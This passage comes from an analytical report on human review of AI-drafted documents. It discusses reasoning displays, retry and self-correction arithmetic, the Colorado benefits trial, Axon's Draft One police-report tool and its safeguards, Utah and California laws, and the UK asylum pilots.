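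These results are hard to apply to drafting. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could find a faulty step by comparing versions. A reviewer normally has only one version. The researchers also put no errors into plain texts about factual questions. The 95.5 percent therefore comes entirely from arithmetic and logic problems and doesn't show how well people would find an invented fact.

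Diagrams of the reasoning have not produced a clear gain either. In *ReTrace* (2025), people made 17 of 18 judgements correctly with the raw reasoning text, 16 with one visual layout and 17 with another. The questions were easy, which left little room for a layout to help.

### When checking the reasoning takes less work than checking the answer

Lim and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier research. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people verify an answer only when doing so takes little enough effort. An explanation can be easy to read without meeting either condition. Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they read them without checking.

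Suppose a draft puts the cost of a programme at £4.2 million, and the displayed reasoning breaks this down into £1.1, £1.4 and £1.7 million for three years. A reviewer can check the sum in seconds, whereas without the reasoning they would first have to work out which years the total covered. The yearly figures could still be invented, but the reviewer knows what to look up in the accounts. The reasoning doesn't save time when the draft cites an invented journal article, because the reviewer still has to search a catalogue, however many reasons are given for citing it.

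In general, a display saves time if

reading time + time to check with the display < time to check without it

Reading 1,500 words of a model's reasoning takes about six minutes at 250 words a minute. If the reviewer could find the appeals section of the briefing in two minutes, going straight to the briefing would be faster and more reliable. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning the least interpretable and found it more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Eight of the nine users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they read a model's reasoning sometimes or often, but the researchers had chosen them for their long experience with models that show it.

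A reviewer can quickly read a list of the documents the model opened and use it to find the source. None of these experiments tested such a list by itself. The nearest evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who gave some people Wikipedia passages to help them judge claims. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read only the passages judged 54 percent of claims correctly, compared with 35 percent for those who read only the explanation and 43 percent for those who read both. The drop from 54 to 43 percent may be due to chance, but adding the explanation brought no visible benefit on these claims.

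### The safeguards in one government drafting tool

The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a UK government transparency record published in December 2025, describes a tool that searches briefing documents and drafts replies to the public with GPT-4o. The record lists two safeguards against hallucination and overreliance: the tool takes information only from the briefings, and staff review every draft before sending it. It does not mention showing staff the model's reasoning.

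The tool is supposed to reply that the information is unavailable when a question is unrelated to the topics in the briefings. That rule probably wouldn't stop it from answering the parent's question about appeals, because the briefings cover appeals and leave out only the deadline. Reasoning that showed the deadline was a guess would help, if someone read it. But the department expects drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one, and the tool to handle about 800 queries a month. Spending six minutes reading the reasoning for each query would add 80 hours of work a month.

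When the department wrote the record, it had compared the tool's output with expected answers, but user testing had not begun. The record therefore has no figures on how many errors staff miss, with or without seeing the model's reasoning.

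## What do prompt editing and retry do to the errors in a draft?

Prompt editing and retry let a reviewer replace a draft they distrust. Neither control identifies errors, so an invented statement that nobody doubts will stay in the document. If a reviewer suspects an error, the result depends on why the model made it and how carefully the reviewer checks the new draft.

### Four ways to ask for another draft

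In the earlier example, the model's reply to a parent gave a 30-day appeal deadline that was not in the briefing. A reviewer who doubts that figure could retry with the same prompt, add the real deadline to the prompt, tell the model to use only the briefing, or ask it to check its own reply.

| Action | Errors it can remove | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Guesses that change from draft to draft | Guesses the model repeats, and mistakes in the prompt or source |
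| Add a missing fact | A guess that filled that gap | Guesses about anything else |
| Restrict the model to given sources | Details that came from the model's training | Misread passages, and mistakes in the sources |
| Ask the model to check its draft | Slips that show on rereading, such as a wrong sum | False statements that fit the rest of the draft |

Repeating the prompt gives the model no new information. The next draft may contain a 28-day deadline, no deadline or the same 30-day deadline.

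Adding the deadline to the prompt means the model no longer has to guess it, but the reviewer has to look it up first and could then type it straight into the draft. Editing the prompt makes more sense when one fact affects many passages. For example, if the model has assumed the wrong kind of appeal, most of the letter will need to change.

Staff can edit the prompt to tell the model to use only the briefing and to write "not stated" where the briefing has no answer. This gives the model an alternative to guessing, but it may still fail to follow the instruction or misstate what the briefing says. The Department for Education's correspondence tool has a similar restriction.

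Supplying sources can also make answers less stable. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that retrieving passages for the model can lower the overall rate of false answers. But a small change in the prompt can change which passages the program retrieves, and so change the answer.

### Why agreement between drafts proves little

Some errors vary from draft to draft, and others recur. Ganesh and colleagues gave two versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, then shuffled the options. The basic version chose different drugs depending on the order. The version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The changing answers would have warned a doctor who retried with the basic version, but the other version's repeated answer might have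 reassured them.

How often answers change depends on the subject. When the researchers varied the structure of the prompt, three older models changed their answers to 50 to 56 percent of one set of medical questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models changed only 18 to 23 percent of their answers, although they got most of the questions wrong. These percentages won't carry over to current drafting tools. But if just reordering the options can change an answer, a reviewer who edits a prompt to fix one sentence needs to check the rest of the new draft too.

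A difference between two drafts is much more informative than a match. Suppose 5 percent of the statements in a draft are false, and a second draft repeats 95 percent of the true statements but only 60 percent of the false ones. The chance that a statement is false is then:

- if the second draft changes or drops it: (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 30 percent
- if the second draft repeats it: (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3 percent

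With these invented rates, a difference means a statement is six times as likely to be false, while a match lowers the risk only from 5 to about 3 percent.

Agreement may be even less informative with more capable models. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well agreement between repeated short answers separates right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions, the best measure of agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81 percent of the time for Llama 3 8B, but only about 65 percent of the time for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is likely because the larger models repeat more of the errors they still make. On questions that nobody can answer, the measure did no better than guessing for the two larger models. Chauhan attributes this to the models confidently inventing the same answer each time. A model asked for a deadline that the briefing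 lacks could make the same kind of error.

A model that contradicts itself less is not necessarily safer. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' scores on a standard test.

### The arithmetic of retry

Suppose a fraction p of drafts contains an error, and the reviewer notices it with probability d. The reviewer presses retry until a draft looks right. They reject a fraction pd of the drafts they read and accept the other 1 − pd, which includes the p(1 − d) with an error they missed. Therefore:

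share of accepted drafts that are wrong = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a draft has a 20 percent chance of containing an error (p = 0.2), a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing it (d = 0.5), and both chances stay the same on each retry, then retrying whenever the reviewer notices an error leaves errors in 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1 percent, of accepted drafts. If the reviewer instead corrects the errors they notice in place, the share is p(1 − d), or 10 percent. With no check, it is 20 percent.

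Retry does slightly worse than correction because the new draft may contain an error that the reviewer misses. The improvement over 20 percent comes from the reviewer's checking, so if the reviewer noticed only one error in ten, retry would leave 18.4 percent of accepted drafts wrong.

The calculation assumes that each draft is independent of the last, that every correction works and that the reviewer never rejects a sound draft. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because errors can recur. Let r be the chance that a retry after a faulty draft is faulty too. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong becomes p(1 − d) / (1 − rd):

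| Chance that the next draft is also faulty (r) | Accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 20% (independent drafts) | 11.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer keeps retrying until they overlook the error, and as many faulty drafts get through as if nobody had checked. This is a worst case because the reviewer has only a 50 percent chance of noticing the same error each time. Someone who has already spotted a false deadline will probably recognise it in the next draft and correct it by hand. The error could be easier to miss if the new draft words it differently or a colleague takes over the review.

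Of the other two assumptions, one favors correcting in place and the other favors retry. The first is that corrections always work. In practice a reviewer might replace a false page number with another wrong one, and with independent drafts, retry becomes the better choice once more than one correction in nine fails. The second is that reviewers never reject sound drafts. Rejecting them makes retry worse, since each new draft may contain an error the reviewer misses. If the reviewer rejects one sound draft in ten, 12.2 percent of accepted drafts are wrong instead of 11.1 percent.

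Retry also wastes checking time on long documents. A letter with 40 statements, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error. Retrying because of one false statement also replaces the other 39, including any the reviewer has already checked. At half a minute per statement, checking the new letter takes another 20 minutes. If the reviewer skims it instead, d will be lower than the formula assumes.

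### Showing people several drafts at once

A reviewer can keep the first draft and compare it with the second, unless the tool deletes the first.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to more than one version of an AI-written passage. They asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three passages. Some gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants answered three questions about what they had read and couldn't look anything up.

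Most people adopted the answer that most of the passages gave, even if they had started with the right one:

| Passages shown | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three, all in agreement | 15 of 16 | 25 of 26 |
| Three, with one disagreeing | 11 of 16 | 27 of 38 |

Disagreement seems to have made people less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. The difference between 15 and 11 out of 16 could easily be due to chance. One participant was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

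People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's abilities lower than people whose passages agreed, but scored about the same on the three questions. After adjusting for how many passages were correct and for other differences, Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved scores for people with two passages but had no clear effect for people with three. The researchers suspect that a third passage was too much to read carefully.

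The researchers suggest showing one output when a model's accuracy is above 90 percent and two when it is lower. That cut-off looks too low for documents that staff sign, because a tool that is 90 percent accurate could still put an error in one draft out of ten. The experiment also used a single question, and participants could only choose the passage that seemed more plausible, whereas a reviewer who has the source can check any statement on which the two outputs disagree.

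Some people don't take disagreement between responses as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several responses had no significant effect on how users perceived the system. Participants sometimes welcomed responses that disagreed, particularly when they asked for advice, and variety could make the model seem more knowledgeable. A policy official might similarly see two incompatible figures as two useful perspectives.

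Comparing drafts by eye is also hard work. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) first watched five people use an ordinary interface to check facts in generated texts. All five generated up to five versions per question, but one said they could not compare more than three. The researchers then built a tool that splits a text into separate claims and marks how many other versions support or contradict each one. All ten people who used it to check a biography said they would never deliberately generate and compare several versions in an ordinary chatbot.

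Their edits show the limits of the method. One participant kept a birth year because over half of the versions gave it. He also kept a claim that no other version supported, because it made sense to him. Others made doubtful details vaguer, changing "2007" to "2000s" or a town to its state. Vaguer wording is less likely to be false, but a letter that says "within a few weeks" doesn't give a parent the exact deadline for an appeal.

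Cheng and colleagues did not compare the errors people caught with and without the tool. Users rated the tool 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it.

### Asking a model to check its own draft

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In its tests, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer easy mistakes, which leaves errors that are harder to fix. If so, asking a better drafting model to check its work might help less.

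Other results are more encouraging, but they come mainly from mathematics, code and reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But some of those methods used outside help, and models that already reason at length before answering improved little while taking much longer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models not specifically trained to reason can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning.

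A wrong step in a calculation usually conflicts with the steps around it, but an invented journal article may not conflict with anything in the draft. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that many factual hallucinations involve no internal contradiction. Unless the model can search a catalogue, it has no more evidence about the article when checking the draft than it had when writing it.

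A reviewer can't rely on an apology either. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples from students' chats in which ChatGPT apologised and changed its answer, sometimes after a student had objected. A new answer given with an apology may also be wrong.

Self-checking can introduce new errors. Suppose a draft has 100 statements, five of them false. The model corrects two of the false ones but also wrongly changes 2 percent of the true ones. On average, the new draft has 3 + 0.02 × 95, or 4.9, false statements, almost as many as before. The reviewer may still trust the new draft more, because the model has supposedly checked it. Asking the model to list doubtful statements instead of rewriting the draft keeps it from changing true ones, though the list may miss errors or include false alarms.

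### The Colorado unemployment-benefits trial

Colorado's labour department tested a tool that let staff steer a draft before the model wrote it and edit it afterwards. Magesh, Martin and colleagues developed the tool with the department and the US Department of Labor, and report on it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). Officials called adjudicators decide whether people who claim unemployment benefits qualify for them. If the worker and the employer disagree about why the job ended, the adjudicator sends them written questions. Many adjudicators kept their own lists of standard questions, which they copied and adapted for each case.

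The tool used two small language models, both versions of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained on past claims. One read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose from these topics and could write custom instructions, such as to add a topic or limit the number of questions. The other model then drafted the questions. The adjudicator could reword or remove any of them and add new ones.

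Eight adjudicators worked on a sample of 200 real past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The researchers planned for four adjudicators to handle each claim, two with the tool and two without, and collected 788 sets of questions. Six members of the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of question sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

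All eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time.

| Measure | Result with the tool, compared with unaided work |
|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter, easily due to chance |
| Questions per set | 4.3 instead of 3.8 |
| Claims on which staff asked questions | 87% in both cases |
| Reviewers' preference | No clear difference |

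The tool helped adjudicators quickly confirm that simple claims needed little work from them. On complex claims, they spent as much time editing the draft as the model had saved.

If the trial had compared the tool only with old records, the department might have credited it with an improvement that staff achieved without it. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions in 54 percent of comparisons with the ones the department had originally sent, and preferred the originals in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have worked more carefully because they were in a study and had no backlog.

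The tool may have helped some people more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided questions were worse than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. That could matter in an office with many new staff, but the finding covers only two people, whom the researchers grouped together based on the pair's survey answers.

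Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and wrote something almost entirely new 1 percent of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. Magesh and colleagues report little evidence of automation bias, but these figures can't show whether staff caught fabrications. In the patient-message simulation, some doctors edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors.

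Questions can also contain fabrications. For example, "Why did you turn down the day shift your manager offered?" is misleading if nobody offered one. The reviewers judged which set of questions would be better to send, and the researchers did not count invented facts, so a set with one false assumption could still win a comparison because it covered the case more fully.

The trial also did not test prompt editing separately. With the tool, adjudicators had suggested topics, custom instructions and an editable draft, and without it they had none of these. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require giving everyone the tool but removing the instruction box for half of them. Even that would test whether instructions improve a first draft, not whether a reviewer who sees a statement that looks false can repair the draft by editing the prompt.

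## Can a tool make staff read a draft before they sign it?

Features for editing the prompt or retrying help only reviewers who already doubt something in a draft, and a reviewer who signs without reading has no reason to doubt anything. Some tools therefore make the reviewer do something before signing.

| Device | What the reviewer must do | What it can prove | How an error can still get through |
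|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder (a marked gap in the draft) | Fill or delete the gap | Someone dealt with that gap | The error is in the text between gaps |
| Seeded error (a known error added on purpose) | Find it and remove it | Someone noticed that sentence | Real errors are harder to spot than the planted one |
| Sign-off statement | Declare that they have checked the draft | Who took responsibility | The reviewer signs without reading |
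| Forced delay or question | Wait, or give an answer | Time passed, or someone gave an answer | The reviewer does something else while waiting, or copies the answer from a faulty draft |

These devices mainly encourage reading, but a reviewer who reads a false statement must also recognise it:

catch rate = share of errors read × share of those recognised and corrected

If police officers read 60 percent of the errors in their drafts and recognise a third of those, they catch 20 percent of the errors. A tool that made them read every word would raise that to at most 33 percent, because they would still fail to recognise two thirds of the errors they read.

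### Placeholders, silly sentences and signatures in Draft One

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that US police wear. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera but does not use the video. An OpenAI language model then turns the transcript into a first-person report, and the officer edits the draft and signs a statement.

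Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample traffic-stop draft with seven placeholders, such as "[INSERT method of speed determination]". They mark details the recording may lack, so they can prevent some omissions. But none prompts the officer to check a statement already in the draft, such as the car's number plate or the speed limit.

Noah Spitzer-Williams, the product's manager, told OFFICER Magazine in *Reporting Live* (2024) that placeholders left in a submitted report also serve as a proofreading check. A leftover placeholder does show that nobody read the report properly. But EFF, a digital-rights organisation that wants police to stop using AI for reports, reported in a July 2025 investigation that officers can quickly delete placeholders, so their absence is much weaker evidence that someone read the report.

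Departments can also have Draft One add absurd sentences that the officer must remove. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. He also quotes Axon's chief executive as saying about this option that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it."

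Suppose an officer reads half of a report's sentences, chosen at random. One planted sentence has a 50 percent chance of revealing that the officer skipped part of the report, and three have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³). In practice the chances are lower, because even someone who is only skimming notices an absurd planted error, such as a flying squirrel. A more realistic error would test attention better, but it would do more harm if it stayed in a filed report.

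Police in Heber City, Utah, got a Draft One report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Anyone who read the report would have noticed the error. Spider's Web's *Policja testuje dwa systemy AI. Oba przerażają mnie jako obywatela* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reports that this happened in a simulated traffic stop and that the text needed thorough correction.

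In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The reviewing officer caught the error and reported that, on the recording, she said there were "no threats or anything like that" (ABC News, as recounted in Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*). But the false threat would have seemed plausible to an officer who read every word of the draft and did not remember the conversation. Removing a planted error about a flying squirrel from the same page would not have made the threat seem less plausible.

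The sign-off also depends on memory. According to EFF's guide to requesting records, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida has officers declare that a report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", that they have made any necessary edits, and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer can sign that honestly without replaying the recording.

Stanley argues that memory is a poor safeguard because later information about an event can change what a person remembers. An officer who reads the AI's draft first may come to remember the incident as the draft describes it. The officer's memory would then not be an independent check on the draft, and the sign-off would add less protection than it seems to.

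EFF found in police records from Frederick, Colorado, that Axon had told the department about a bug that let officers bypass the guardrails against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions. Even when the guardrails work, the log records requests for drafts, signatures and changes to settings, but not how long an officer spent on the text or what they changed in it.

Draft One did not keep the first draft either. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the tool to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replies that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the software and the officer.

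A department can count the errors left in a filed report by comparing it with the recording. But without the first draft, it can't calculate what share of the errors the officer caught, because it doesn't know how many the draft contained.

### Which safeguards agencies switched off

Government documents show police agencies turning off tools that indicate which reports AI wrote, according to a summary by the radio programme Marketplace. The journalist Tekendra Parmar first reported this in the Mother Jones article *Government Documents Show Police Disabling AI Oversight Tools*. Marketplace then ran an interview on the subject in September 2025, *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports*.

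According to records that EFF obtained, a sergeant in Frederick told Axon that the department could identify its Draft One reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after the department turned it off.

Agencies have also loosened Draft One's default restriction, which excludes incidents that involve felonies or arrests. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most active users had the tool available for all incidents.

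These settings affect different risks. Prosecutors and defence lawyers can learn from a disclosure that AI was involved, and a limit on incident types reduces the harm an error can do. Neither makes the officer read the draft, so turning them off would not necessarily reduce the share of errors officers catch. Seeded errors are meant to make officers read the draft, but that option was off by default.

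### The case for the product, and the cost of careful review

Axon argues that the draft itself contains few errors and that trained officers correct the rest. Spitzer-Williams told OFFICER Magazine that the company had "turned off the creativity" so that the model would stick to the transcript, but this does not help when the transcript includes dialogue from a Disney film. Axon had also tested the tool on several hundred real recordings and found no statistically significant differences by the subject's race. Spitzer-Williams added that officers had begun to describe more aloud on camera, which gives the software more information and could reduce omissions.

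Agencies mostly praise the time saved. The Associated Press (2024) reported that a sergeant in Oklahoma City had Draft One write the first version of a report on a search of nearly an hour, which would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes to write up. Police in Campbell, California, estimated that the tool saved about 50 hours in its first month of testing, according to KQED. A sergeant in Heber City said he saved six to eight hours a week.

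The most widely quoted figure comes from Fort Collins, Colorado, where a sergeant told Police Magazine that report-writing time had fallen by 82 percent. KQED reports that the department's officers average eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without it, a reduction of 65 percent. An officer who finishes a report in eight minutes can't have replayed an hour of audio to check it.

Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, considered the 82 percent figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. He and a lieutenant in the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department ran a trial there to measure the time saved. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered randomised trial of 85 officers in the patrol division, in which those who switched to Draft One did not save a meaningful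 amount of time.

The trial can't show whether the officers reviewed their drafts well. They may have spent the time they saved on careful checking, or the drafts may have needed a lot of rewriting. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after three months. According to EFF, their deputy chief gave the first explanation, saying that the time officers spent reviewing reports cut into the savings.

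A police department that buys a drafting tool to save time has a reason to refuse seeded errors, because any feature that makes officers read more slowly reduces the time saved. The harm from an uncaught error falls largely on the defendant, who has no say in the tool's settings.

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warned police executives that scrutiny may fade after dozens of seemingly accurate reports, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). Planting a false sentence in every draft could counteract this by ensuring there is always an error to find. But if officers learn that the planted errors are always absurd, they may look only for absurd ones.

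### What two studies of report quality measured

In its own study, Axon compared 59 reports that officers had written alone with 59 that they had drafted with the tool and then edited. The reports came from customers who had agreed to share data. Twenty-four outside experts rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which had been drafted with the tool.

| Rating | Officers alone | Draft One and officer |
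|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Axon credits the results partly to calibration that keeps the reports "factual and reliable", but none of the five ratings measures whether a statement is true. A highly relevant invented detail, such as the false threat in the Australian test, could raise the completeness score, because the experts rated whether a report included relevant facts.

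In a later study, Adams and his co-authors asked 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, with an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports, to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports came from officers using Draft One. The reviewers did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th on perceived accuracy. Overall quality ratings did not clearly differ, although the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six individual measures.

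The accuracy result is weaker than it first appears. Testing six measures makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Agreement between the six scores adds little evidence, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few poor ones could also have a large effect on the result.

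The supervisors who reviewed the reports had a lower opinion of the AI-assisted ones, but they approved about 22 percent of reports in each group. An office that relied on these supervisors to catch what the officer missed would therefore have gained no extra protection against the tool's errors.

Neither the two quality studies nor the trial on writing time counted the factual errors left in filed reports, so we don't know whether officers who use Draft One file more false statements than their colleagues, or fewer. None of the three compared reports with and without placeholders, seeded errors or a sign-off, so they can't show whether Axon's safeguards work.

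### Making people think before they accept advice

Outside policing, researchers have tested forced delays and questions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals shown in pictures, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

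People who faced one of these obstacles accepted wrong advice less often than people who only received an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an office might see the smallest gains among the staff it most wants to slow down.

The dislike matters because agencies choose their own settings, and their response to Axon's silly sentences fits the same pattern. A supplier that relied on customer satisfaction would be inclined to remove an obstacle even if it worked.

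Tests with language models have given mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate numbers from pictures. Everyone answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. The researchers tried adding a warning, highlighting uncertain parts and leaving the final answer out of the advice so that people had to work it out.

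These changes made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who became more suspicious of everything might delete true statements along with false ones.

A tool's questions can also challenge the AI's output. In *"It makes you think"* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help and showed some of them short critiques of the AI's suggestions. The critiques could prompt more critical thinking. The study doesn't show whether similar critiques would help someone find a false date in a letter, and 24 people are too few to show a modest effect.

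The purple highlights in the MIT and Accenture experiment showed that making people take longer is not enough by itself. A tool could lock the signature button for the two and a half minutes it takes to read a 600-word report, but an officer could spend that time on the phone instead of reading.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output seems the most promising of Buçinca and colleagues' obstacles for drafted documents, because it gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. Stanley proposes a version for police, in which officers record a spoken account of the incident and software transcribes and tidies it. The recording would preserve what the officer remembered before reading any AI text.

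A tool that drafts from camera audio could show the officer a few questions before the draft. An officer who answered "no" to "Did she report any threats?" would have a reason to stop at a sentence describing a threat. If the question came after the draft, the officer might take the answer from the false sentence. Answering the questions first would add perhaps a minute. An officer who had not heard or had forgotten that part of the conversation could still answer incorrectly.

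### What Utah and California require

Two US states have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on 7 May 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 524 that October, and it became section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A statement that the record contains AI-generated content | A set statement that names each AI program, on every page or in the text |
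| Certification | The author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the contents, and the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it as long as the official report |
| Audit trail | None | Who used the AI, and which video and audio it drew on |
| Tools covered | Any generative AI | Tools that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |

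Both states rely on a signature as proof of review. California's wording is stricter than the Palm Beach declaration because an officer must verify that the facts are true, not just that they match the officer's memory. But an officer can sign either text without reading the draft, and neither law requires placeholders, seeded errors, a delay or a count of errors.

The duty to keep first drafts is the larger change. A defence lawyer who obtained the draft could see which statements came from the software, and an auditor could compare the draft, the final report and the recording to find which errors the officer caught. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which should make it harder to treat a corrected error as the officer's own.

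The statute defines the first draft as the "initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer presses retry, a literal reading would require the agency to keep the rejected draft, but not necessarily the second one, which the officer edited and signed.

California's definition of AI may also fail to cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot, because that involves neither a camera recording nor dictation. Police1 describes a federal case in Chicago in which at least one immigration agent had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report. Utah's broader definition would cover a state or local officer who did the same.

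Draft One did not keep first drafts when California passed its law, and EFF had warned that the law would make using it unlawful. Police in Fresno already had a disclosure, a signed acknowledgement and an audit trail, but were still working with their supplier on how to preserve drafts, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025).

A 2025 order from the San Diego Police Department cites the new law and bans any AI program the department has not approved. The department had approved none for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains the law's requirements to staff and says that a change to the policy manual or a field directive will follow.

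According to the Utah Legislature's summary, a 2026 bill would require agencies to publish their AI policies and how they use certain settings. This could show the public which agencies had turned off a safeguard, but it would not require those agencies to turn it back on.

Recent cases in Arizona show how little a court can learn from a disclosure and a signature. In one from Gilbert, the officer declared having reviewed a Draft One report "in detail" and made any necessary edits. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanour allegations but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected a felony allegation because the facts in the report did not support it.

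In a drink-driving case, Fenzel found no probable cause and released the suspect. The report came from another tool, Truleo, and included a statement that all its facts were based on the officer's account. That account was not in the court papers, so Fenzel could not tell which allegations the officer had written and which the software had. California's rule on first drafts would preserve the AI's version for comparison with the officer's account, but it does not require an agency to keep a separate record of what the officer remembered before reading the draft.

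## What have trials in government offices and hospitals measured?

Most official trials of AI drafting tools have measured how much time staff save and whether they like the tool. In its asylum pilots, the UK Home Office also checked the AI summaries for errors. But specialists removed the faulty ones before caseworkers saw them, so the pilots couldn't measure how many of the errors caseworkers would have caught.

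### The two asylum pilots

Home Office caseworkers decide asylum claims based partly on an interview with the claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's policy information about claimants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the department to suspend both tools.

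Caseworkers sign a decision on the claim, not the AI's summary, so an uncaught error here is one they carry over from the summary into the decision.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024. The pilot of the summary tool had two eight-week phases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
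| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Staff interviewed | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

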